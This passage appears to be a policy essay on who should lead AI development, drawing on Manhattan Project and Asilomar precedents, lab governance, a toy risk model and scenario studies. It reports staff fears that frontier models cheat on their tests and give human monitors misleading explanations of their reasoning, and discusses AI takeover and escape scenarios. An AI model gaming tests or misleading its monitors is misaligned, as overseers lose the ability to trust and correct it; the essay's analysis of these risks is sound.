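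The government put the question to four senior scientists: Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi. They reported in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that their fellow scientists disagreed with one another. The four could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also said they had no special competence in political and military problems. Five days later the committee advising on the bomb agreed with their conclusion, according to the US Department of Energy.

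A vote of the staff might not have stopped the bombing either. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, gave the choices of 150 people at the laboratory that July:

| Preferred course | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Demonstrate it in the United States to Japanese representatives, then offer the same chance | 39 | 26% |
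| Demonstrate it publicly, but don't use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Most of the scientists wanted Japan to have another chance to surrender before the bomb's full use. But 61% chose one of two options that involved military action in Japan. The ballot didn't define "military demonstration". Only 13% ruled out using the bomb in the war.

The physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American bomb project, tried to reach the president directly. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which he signed with 69 others, argued that America's lead brought an "obligation of restraint". It asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Even this petition left the decision to Truman and didn't ask for control by scientists.

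Truman never saw the petition. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes how it went up the chain of command to General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, who didn't send it to the Secretary of War's office until August. An assistant there filed it as secret. Groves's secrecy rules had also kept many workers from knowing they were making a bomb, so few people could sign. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate the petition by arguing that scientists should not apply political pressure. Few of the signers could keep working in the weapons industry after the war.

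The Chicago scientists had almost no leverage. The army had the bombs, the law stopped the scientists from appealing to the public, and by July 1945 the project no longer needed most of them. They would have had more leverage a year earlier, when the project couldn't have finished without them. But most had joined out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first, and that fear lasted until Germany's defeat. Joseph Rotblat, who later helped found the Pugwash conferences, left in late 1944 after learning that the Germans had no serious bomb programme, but hardly anyone followed him.

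### A scientific agency for the atom

After the war the government did ask scientists to help design international controls. The result was *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report. Oppenheimer was the only physicist among its five authors. The others ran or advised large companies and public utilities.

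The report proposed an international authority that would itself mine uranium, make bomb material and study explosives, and would let countries do safer work under licence. Any uranium mine not run by the authority would then be a warning sign, whereas a lawful national mine could secretly supply a weapons programme. The report rejected a ban enforced by inspectors alone because guarding a single uranium enrichment plant might take 300 of them, and few talented people would want a career spent looking for signs of bad faith. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind, and they couldn't search for a kind of factory they had never heard of.

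The plan had failed by early 1947, for political reasons. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes how Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, added punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on nuclear weapons first and controls afterwards, refused to give up its veto, and kept working on its own bomb. Oppenheimer's knowledge let him shape the American proposal but gave him no power over Baruch or the Soviet government.

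The report's point about inspectors applies to AI too. A regulator that only reads companies' safety reports will struggle to recognise a new training method, or a new way of hiding one. An independent body would need researchers who work on frontier models themselves, and would have to offer them work interesting enough to keep them from joining the companies.

### Asilomar and the pause in gene splicing

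Biologists did restrain themselves in the 1970s. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with genes from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters. He also planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but postponed that step after another biologist telephoned to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991) describes the debate that followed. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment that might have spread antibiotic resistance, toxins or the genes of cancer-causing viruses. Berg (2004), in a later essay also called *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, wrote that everyone complied.

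In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and voted to resume paused research on recombinant DNA under safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set four levels of containment matched to the estimated risk, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms with airlocks. For riskier work, it required scientists to use weakened microbes that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. It deferred the most dangerous experiments, including any with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs. Four or five people voted against the statement, including James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had helped call for the pause.

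These scientists had leverage that the Chicago petitioners lacked. They did the experiments themselves, so they could halt them by agreement, and their funder could enforce the rules. The day after the conference, a committee of the National Institutes of Health adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

Self-interest helped as well. Lawyers at the conference warned about liability and government regulation, and Fredrickson thought their warnings made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. *Trust in Science* cites Berg's own account that researchers feared a public debate would bring crippling restrictions. The activist group Science for the People sent the conference an open letter arguing that molecular biologists couldn't regulate the field wisely on their own, but participants never formally discussed it.

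The people who understood the technique didn't always understand the danger. When one panel proposed strict rules for bacteria, the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked which of its members had handled germs capable of causing epidemics. They admitted they had too little experience. By 2004, Berg wrote, the overwhelming view was that those who doubted the risk had been right, since hundreds of millions of experiments had caused no documented harm to public health. The scientists had erred towards caution, but the drawbacks were modest because they could relax the rules as they learned more. If they had been too lax instead, they might have been unable to correct the mistake.

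Asilomar also shows the reach and limits of shared scientific norms. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how the European Molecular Biology Organization helped shape guidelines in both Europe and the United States. At the conference, a Soviet delegate said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. But the Soviet Union was then expanding a secret biological weapons programme that used the new genetics, and the agreement did nothing to stop it.

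Berg doubted that the same approach would work for disputes involving commercial interests or deep moral disagreement. In 1975 gene splicing had no products, and scientists settled the question before either side was committed to a position. AI researchers tried something similar in January 2017, when they met at Asilomar and drew up 23 principles. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the principles, but no funder could make following them a condition of funding, and the two men's companies now compete at the frontier.

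### Laboratories that researchers founded for safety

People who worried about dangerous AI founded three of today's leading developers. DeepMind's founders sold it to Google in 2014 on condition that Google set up an ethics board. They later spent years seeking more independence, until Google ended the talks in 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported. OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015, partly as a counterweight to Google. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A year later it created a for-profit arm to pay for computing power.

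Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that they wanted to put safety first from the beginning, but believed they had to build advanced models to do so. One of them, Jared Kaplan, had been a tenured professor of theoretical physics. Anthropic now leads public rankings of AI developers, and its founders control most shareholder votes, so it is the closest existing test of the first form of scientists' control.

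Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top grade in the Future of Life Institute's safety index in December 2025, so founders who care about safety may well improve a company's precautions. But these founders haven't slowed the race. Each new laboratory gave the existing ones another competitor, which in Armstrong's model usually makes a race more dangerous. Amodei now says that only a law could make his competitors follow the limits he wants.

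### How much power staff have

Employees can have a great deal of power without a formal veto. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman reinstated by threatening to leave together.

Staff who wanted more caution were fewer and left one at a time. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, two of OpenAI's most senior advocates for safety research, resigned. They led the team working on how to control future superintelligent systems, and OpenAI had promised that team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by 2023. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team after they left, and their departures didn't stop any product.

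Publicity worked better on a narrower problem, OpenAI's exit agreements. That month Vox revealed that departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms within days. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies not to punish staff who warned the public about risks. California's SB 53 now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks.

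By late 2026 such worries had apparently become much more common. On 24 November Axios, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted their companies could safely release their strongest models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some staff thought the problems were fixable and others wanted training to stop. Staff worried that training by reward can teach a model to cheat on its tests, and that the strongest models sometimes gave human monitors misleading explanations of their reasoning. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* adds that some employees feared their leaders would put profit before safety.

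Two dozen anonymous sources can't show what most of the staff believe, and the companies' replies committed them to little. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. But Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of a recent model to strengthen security. Delaying training holds up capability work itself, unlike restricting a release. The report doesn't give the length of the delay or attribute it to staff pressure.

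If hundreds of researchers refused to train the next model, either company would find it hard to continue. But they would have to act together, and they might expect a rival to overtake their company. Their shares also give them a reason to stay, although those who have already sold some can better afford to leave. Like the atomic scientists, AI researchers will probably have the most leverage before the work is finished. Anthropic's central estimate is that AI already makes its research nearly twice as fast, and a company whose AI systems did all the research could ignore a strike.

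### Bengio's non-profit laboratories

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, called in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) for several highly secure non-profit laboratories to develop defences against AI systems that escape human control. Several governments would oversee the laboratories, which would be free of commercial pressure from the start. Having more than one laboratory would avoid relying on a single group's judgement or giving that group all the power.

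In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, with about $30 million. It aims to build what he calls Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals. Scientist AI could be used to check other AI systems, by estimating the chance that an AI agent's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high.

LawZero can't decide what the leading developer builds. Anthropic's computing commitments alone are more than 20,000 times LawZero's starting budget. LawZero's influence depends on companies adopting its methods or governments requiring them to. A publicly funded network could do more, because its scientists could study frontier systems without having to sell them, much as the Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an authority that would do its own research. The network's funding would have to be reliable, since OpenAI began as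 a non-profit and changed when it needed more computing power.

### Would scientists be more cautious?

The largest survey of AI researchers suggests that scientists as a group wouldn't clearly favour slowing down. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The typical respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. But when asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose slower than the current pace, 27% the current pace and 38% faster.

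Researchers were also more hopeful than the public. In Pew Research Center surveys published in April 2025, 56% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. Most people in both groups worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

These surveys predate the models that alarmed staff in 2026, so researchers may be more cautious now. They also cover the whole field, including many people who have never worked on a frontier model. A panel drawn from all published AI researchers might split over whether to slow down, while one drawn from people who study loss of control would probably vote to slow down. Whoever appointed the panel would therefore have much of the power meant for the scientists. Both panels would probably support spending more on safety, since about 70% of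 the researchers in the 2023 survey wanted safety research prioritized more.

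## How the three factors can be weighed together

The three factors should be weighed together because the value of a longer lead depends on who holds it. A longer lead gives a careful leader more time to make its AI safe, but gives a dangerous one more time to misuse it. The leader's identity therefore matters more when the lead is long.

### Open Philanthropy's spreadsheet

Karnofsky compares two leaders by the chance and the value of each long-run outcome. The same method works for any combination of lead size, country and governance. Changing one of these factors at a time shows which affects the total expected value most.

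Open Philanthropy tried to weigh these factors together in a project led by Tom Davidson and Joe Carlsmith, which Karnofsky described in an appendix to his 2022 *detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century*. A single rough spreadsheet covered each country's odds of gaining a "decisive lead" in AI, how much various policies would change those odds, and the odds of each outcome if a given country had that lead.

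Karnofsky warned that the result was hard to follow and "probably brittle", because small modelling choices might change it a great deal. He thought people would be right to mock anyone who relied on it, as it stood, for a high-stakes decision. The team instead used it to try many combinations of assumptions, looking for conclusions that held under most of them and for assumptions that mattered enough to deserve more research.

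### A worked example

A much smaller model shows how the factors interact. All its numbers are invented. Let L be the lead in months and s the share of it that the leader spends on safety. Then

risk of losing control = 0.3 × exp(−0.1 × s × L)

With no safety work the risk is 30%, and each month of safety work removes about a tenth of whatever risk remains. If the leader keeps control of its AI, it may still abuse its power by using the AI to escape every check on it. A longer lead gives it more opportunity. For a leader that nobody can easily stop, the chance of abuse is 2% per month of lead. For one that courts, a board or a legislature can stop, it is 0.5%. So

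chance of a good outcome = (1 − risk of losing control) × (1 − risk of abuse)

| Leader | 3-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Checked, spends 80% of its lead on safety | 75% | 83% |
| Unchecked, spends 20% | 67% | 58% |
| Checked, spends 20% | 71% | 72% |
| Unchecked, spends 80% | 72% | 67% |

With a year's lead, the careful, checked leader does 9.6 months of safety work, which cuts its risk of losing control to 11.5%. Its risk of abuse is 6%, so its chance of a good outcome is 83% (88.5% × 94%). The hasty, unchecked leader does only 2.4 months of safety work in the same year. Its risk of losing control is still 24% and its risk of abuse is also 24%, so its chance of a good outcome is 58%.

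Going from three months to twelve therefore adds 7.9 percentage points if the leader is careful and checked, and takes away 9.4 if it is hasty and unchecked. Suppose the leader will be one or the other, and p is the chance that it is careful and checked. The longer lead is worth having when

7.9 × p > 9.4 × (1 − p), which means p > 54%

With these numbers, checks matter more than carefulness for making a long lead safe. A careful leader that nobody can stop does worse with a longer lead, because the added risk of abuse outweighs the risk its safety work removes. Even for a careful leader that is subject to checks, the chance of a good outcome peaks at about 85% with a 19-month lead and then falls, because each further month of safety work removes less risk while the risk of abuse keeps growing at the same rate.

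The leader's country is evidence about p. Suppose an observer thinks a leader based in country A has a 65% chance of being careful and checked, and a leader based in country B has a 30% chance. Nine more months of lead then add 1.9 points if the leader is in A and subtract 4.2 if it is in B. Having A ahead instead of B adds 2.7 points when the lead is three months and 8.8 when it is twelve. Someone who expects leads to stay short therefore has much less reason to care which country is ahead.

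Knowing a developer's country is less useful once an observer knows who controls the developer, what it spends on safety and who can stop it. It still helps, because the country's government can take over the project, and the observer then has to judge the government instead of the company.

The example leaves out rivals' responses to a longer lead, which are central to the race models. It also treats a month of lead the same whether the leader sped up or its rival slowed down, though only a slower rival gives the world more time.

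### How fragile the answer is

Changing one assumption at a time moves the 54% threshold a long way:

| Change to the example | Chance of a careful, checked leader needed for the longer lead to help |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| Risk of losing control starts at 60% | 4% |
| Risk of losing control starts at 10% | No chance is high enough |
| Abuse of power is half as bad as losing control | 19% |
| Abuse of power is twice as bad as losing control | 86% |

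If the starting risk is 60%, safety work removes so much risk that even the hasty leader's few months of it nearly make up for the extra risk of abuse. If the starting risk is 10%, safety work has little risk to remove, and the careful leader's chance of a good outcome falls from 90.8% to 90.4% as its lead grows. The choice of leader still matters in that case, because with a year's lead the careful, checked leader has a 90% chance of a good outcome and the hasty, unchecked one has a 70% chance.

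Real estimates of the starting risk differ by more than this, from below 5% to above 95% in the informal survey that Karnofsky cited. People who disagree about whether to extend a country's lead may therefore really disagree about how hard alignment is.

The leader's values matter almost as much. Karnofsky's overview on Cold Takes gives one reason why rule by a few people might be less terrible than extinction. With advanced enough technology, a ruler could give everyone freedom and wealth while giving up very little. But the ruler might also be "crazy or horrible", and then wouldn't do even that. Someone who gives more weight to that possibility should want stronger evidence about the leader before helping it get further ahead.

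### Two beliefs behind most of the disagreement

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. People who hold the *dominance doctrine* expect the first developer of superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Those who hold the *extinction doctrine* expect progress to be just as fast, but think humanity will lose control of the superintelligence. Those who hold the *replacement doctrine* expect AI to do much of today's human work without overturning the balance of power or ending civilisation.

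The groups differ on whether people can control superintelligence and on how much AI will change the world. Someone who thinks control is possible and expects enormous change has good reason to care who leads. Someone who thinks control is impossible has little reason to care, and someone who expects AI to resemble earlier industrial technologies can treat the lead as an ordinary economic advantage. Amadori and colleagues note that many experts hedge between the doctrines. Hedging makes sense when the evidence is this thin, but people who hedge still have to decide how much weight to give each doctrine.

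The speed of AI progress affects how large a lead can become. Karnofsky's appendix describes three possibilities. If AI went from not very capable to able to take over the world within weeks, a small organisation with a small head start could decide everything. If the change took five to ten years, a few companies or one country could build a self-reinforcing lead. If clear signs appeared well over a decade before any point of no return, the major countries would probably stay close to one another throughout.

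Parikh, in *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, applies similar reasoning to a plan for one power to dominate AI. The plan could work if that power had a large lead or if AI were easy to control, because it would then have time to make its systems safe. It could also work if progress were so fast that a small lead quickly became a large advantage. But a developer with a two-month lead still has only two months for safety work, however far ahead its technology gets, unless its AI systems can do most of that work reliably.

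### Nine strategic visions

*Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares nine visions of how the world could get safely through the arrival of powerful AI. It assesses each vision's feasibility and its effect on three risks: takeover by misaligned AI, war, and the concentration of power in a small group. The visions differ in how far governments get involved, how centralised AI development is, and how the major powers deal with one another.

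The comparison is most useful for testing policies. Better cybersecurity at AI developers looks desirable in almost every vision, but a longer American lead over China looks less valuable in visions that try to keep everyone safe by preserving an international balance of power, since a growing lead would upset that balance. Whether to extend the lead therefore depends on whether superiority or balance offers better protection. Delaney and colleagues trace the choice between visions to factual uncertainties, including how fast AI will progress and how much it will change relations between states.

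Some researchers look for policies that don't require knowing whether it matters who leads. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and keep as many options open as it can, rather than aim to win a race to advanced AI or try to slow everyone down. This strategy suits someone with little confidence in any forecast. It would be a poor choice if one of the more extreme forecasts were right, because a country that kept its options open could miss the chance to secure a lead or negotiate a halt.

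### RAND's eight scenarios

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight futures. The paper, written for RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments, considers whether one developer or several reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) and who gains power as a result.

| Result | Several developers in a close race | One clear leader |
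|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | **Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads:** allies share AGI and restrict rivals' chips | **The New '90s:** Washington controls AGI, with rivals over a year behind |
| US adversaries gain | **Cold War 2:** China reaches parity and both sides arm | **Authoritarian Advantage:** AGI suits dictatorships and China spreads it abroad |
| Both lose power | **The Wild Frontier:** AGI is cheap and almost anyone can build it | **The AGI Coup:** AI systems escape human control |
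| Development stops | **The Corked Bottle:** a treaty follows an accident, and both powers cheat | **Mushroom Cloud Computing:** China turns to force to avoid falling behind |

A large American lead could produce either the New '90s or the Mushroom Cloud Computing scenario. In the New '90s, export controls and tight security help keep rivals too weak to challenge the United States. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China sees the growing lead and the chip restrictions as economic strangulation, much as Japan saw American sanctions before Pearl Harbor, and may move against Taiwan. Pavel and colleagues note that China, unlike Japan in 1941, has nuclear weapons and close trade ties with the rest of the world, which might restrain it. But they add that its beliefs about AGI could lead to war even if the technology turned out to be less powerful than it feared. According to Rendall and colleagues,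 analysts since Thucydides have seen uneven growth, and the resulting shifts in power, as a cause of war. Anyone who treats a twelve-month lead as safe is therefore assuming that the runner-up will tolerate it.

Authoritarian Advantage suggests that a country could rank first on every capability index, the usual measure of a lead, and still lose influence. In this scenario, China gets ahead by using AI across its economy and selling surveillance systems and infrastructure abroad, while the United States struggles with unemployment and unrest. AGI also helps with an old problem of dictatorships, because a loyal AI adviser might tell a dictator the truth, whereas officials tend to tell him what he wants to hear.

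The effects of having one developer or several depend on how much AGI costs to build and whether it helps attackers more than defenders. If AGI is expensive, only large companies and states can compete, as in the Cold War 2 scenario. If it is cheap, export controls fail, as in the Wild Frontier. In the coalition scenario, attackers gain no more from AGI than defenders do, so wide use makes society more resilient. In the New '90s, AI finds security flaws much more easily than it fixes them, so the American government takes direct control.

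RAND's researchers interviewed 26 experts, chose scenarios for their impact instead of their likelihood, and gave none of them a probability. They also sorted the outcomes by their effect on American power. A person in Brazil or India would have to rate the same scenarios again, and might not rank the New '90s far above Cold War 2. Even for Americans, a gain in national power isn't the same as a good outcome, since the New '90s assumes that the government can manage the social disruption and deploy AGI safely. All four scenarios in which a state gains power also depend on developers keeping their systems at least broadly under control. In the AGI Coup, where a few well-funded companies fail to do so, it makes no difference which company was ahead.

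### Karnofsky's case for putting misalignment first

Karnofsky considered it "enormously important" who leads in transformative AI, but thought people generally overrated the question compared with the risk of misaligned AI. He argued that almost every other question about AI stops mattering if AI systems defeat humanity. He also argued that alignment work is useful whoever leads, whereas helping one country or company get ahead is useful only if it turns out to be a good leader. He doubted that people could judge who would be a good leader, partly because they tend to overrate leaders who resemble themselves.

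In the worked example, Karnofsky is right when leads are short. With a three-month lead, halving the starting risk of losing control raises the chance of a good outcome by 12 to 13 percentage points, depending on the leader, while replacing the hasty, unchecked leader with the careful, checked one raises it by 8. With a twelve-month lead, halving the starting risk adds only 5 to 9 points, and replacing the leader adds 25. His view therefore depends on believing that misalignment is a serious risk, that people can reduce it, and that no leader will get so far ahead that its character largely determines the outcome.

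He also suggested a way to make it matter less who leads. Two equally matched countries could agree in advance to share resources and territory, so that neither had to fear a winner-take-all contest. He didn't know whether anyone could enforce such a deal. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, gives some theoretical support to the hope of cooperation. Root extends a game between rival states to include shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that under some conditions the states can cooperate to stop AGI from spreading.

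### The view that no leader can use a lead safely

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reject the comparison. In *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that it makes no difference whether good or bad people build superintelligence, because an AI doesn't automatically take on its builders' preferences and nobody knows how to make it do so. People usually solve such problems through long trial and error, they write, but a mistake with superintelligence would leave no chance to try again. They compare AI developers unfavourably with the operators of the Chernobyl nuclear reactor, who had a well-understood machine and safety manuals, even though they ignored the manuals.

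The formula from the worked example can represent their view if the starting risk is 95% and each month of safety work is a twentieth as effective. The chance of a good outcome is then between 5% and 9% for every leader and lead in the first table. Twenty years of full-time safety work would lower the risk of losing control from 95% to 29%, but no leader will ever be twenty years ahead, so only a halt that binds everyone could provide that much time.

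Barnett and Scher, also at MIRI, object to a race on other grounds as well. For an American national project to succeed, they argue, it would have to:

- keep its lead over other countries
- keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists
- avoid a war
- overcome any limits on hardware or software
- avoid building misaligned AI
- turn better AI into a decisive advantage
- prevent a power grab at home

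If each of these steps had an independent 90% chance, the project would have a 48% chance of success. The steps aren't independent, since a competent government would probably do well on several of them, and a country might do reasonably well without a decisive advantage. Still, so many steps have to go right that someone could oppose a race without sharing Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty about alignment.

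Yudkowsky and Soares's case for a halt depends on whether developers can learn to control superintelligence by practising on weaker systems. They think the lessons won't carry over well enough. Greenblatt and Larsen expect AI systems that are still controllable to do much of the safety research, which would make each month of a lead far more productive. If Greenblatt and Larsen are right, a lead of months matters, and so does who holds it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a leader's most important quality is its willingness to stop and to help stop everyone else.

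A halt also has drawbacks. Barnett and Scher call it difficult to achieve, slow to deliver AI's benefits and incomplete as a strategy, because the world would still have to decide when to start again. They distinguish a halt from an *off switch*, the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work on demand, and argue that even people who are relaxed about alignment should want one. Their argument is strong because the same monitoring could help against terrorists, and the decision to halt could be left until there was better evidence. But whoever operated the switch would hold a great deal of power, so the question of who has final control would arise again over the switch itself.

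### Ranking kinds of project

Some people concerned with AI safety informally rank three ways of building superintelligence by how much time each would leave for safety work. They consider a race between companies the most dangerous. They see an American government project, perhaps with allies, as safer because it might have one to three years to spare. They consider an international coalition the safest because it might have ten years or more, enough to try different ways of building AI.

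The ranking is less convincing once other risks are considered. A coalition that included authoritarian states might make a permanent dictatorship more likely, and a national project concentrates power more than several companies do. Defenders of the ranking reply that if superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive advantage, power will be concentrated anyway, and it is better for several governments to share it than for one company to hold it all. This reply fails if no one gains such an advantage. Barnett and Scher do not credit a national project with providing more time, and they rate it no better than competing companies on loss of control.

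In *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, the best strategy depends mainly on how hard alignment is and how soon powerful AI will arrive. Cooperative development works best if alignment is fairly easy and powerful AI is still some way off. Seeking a strategic advantage becomes more attractive if AI will arrive soon or alignment is moderately hard, especially when cooperation looks unlikely, but this strategy itself creates the most risk. A global moratorium may be necessary if alignment is very hard or time is extremely short, though it is the hardest strategy to carry out.

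*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks plans by the political will behind them. Greenblatt estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover under Plan A, which has strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, and a 75% risk under an added Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Greenblatt still recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D, which rely heavily on the staff and managers of AI companies, rather than the much safer Plan A.

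The recommendation makes sense if the safer plans are much harder to achieve. Lifland later estimated for *AI 2040* that an agreement between the United States and China would raise the chance of avoiding a takeover by 47 percentage points over Plan D, while restraint by the leading developer alone would raise it by 15. A campaigner choosing between the two should therefore seek the developer's restraint only if that campaign is more than three times as likely to succeed.
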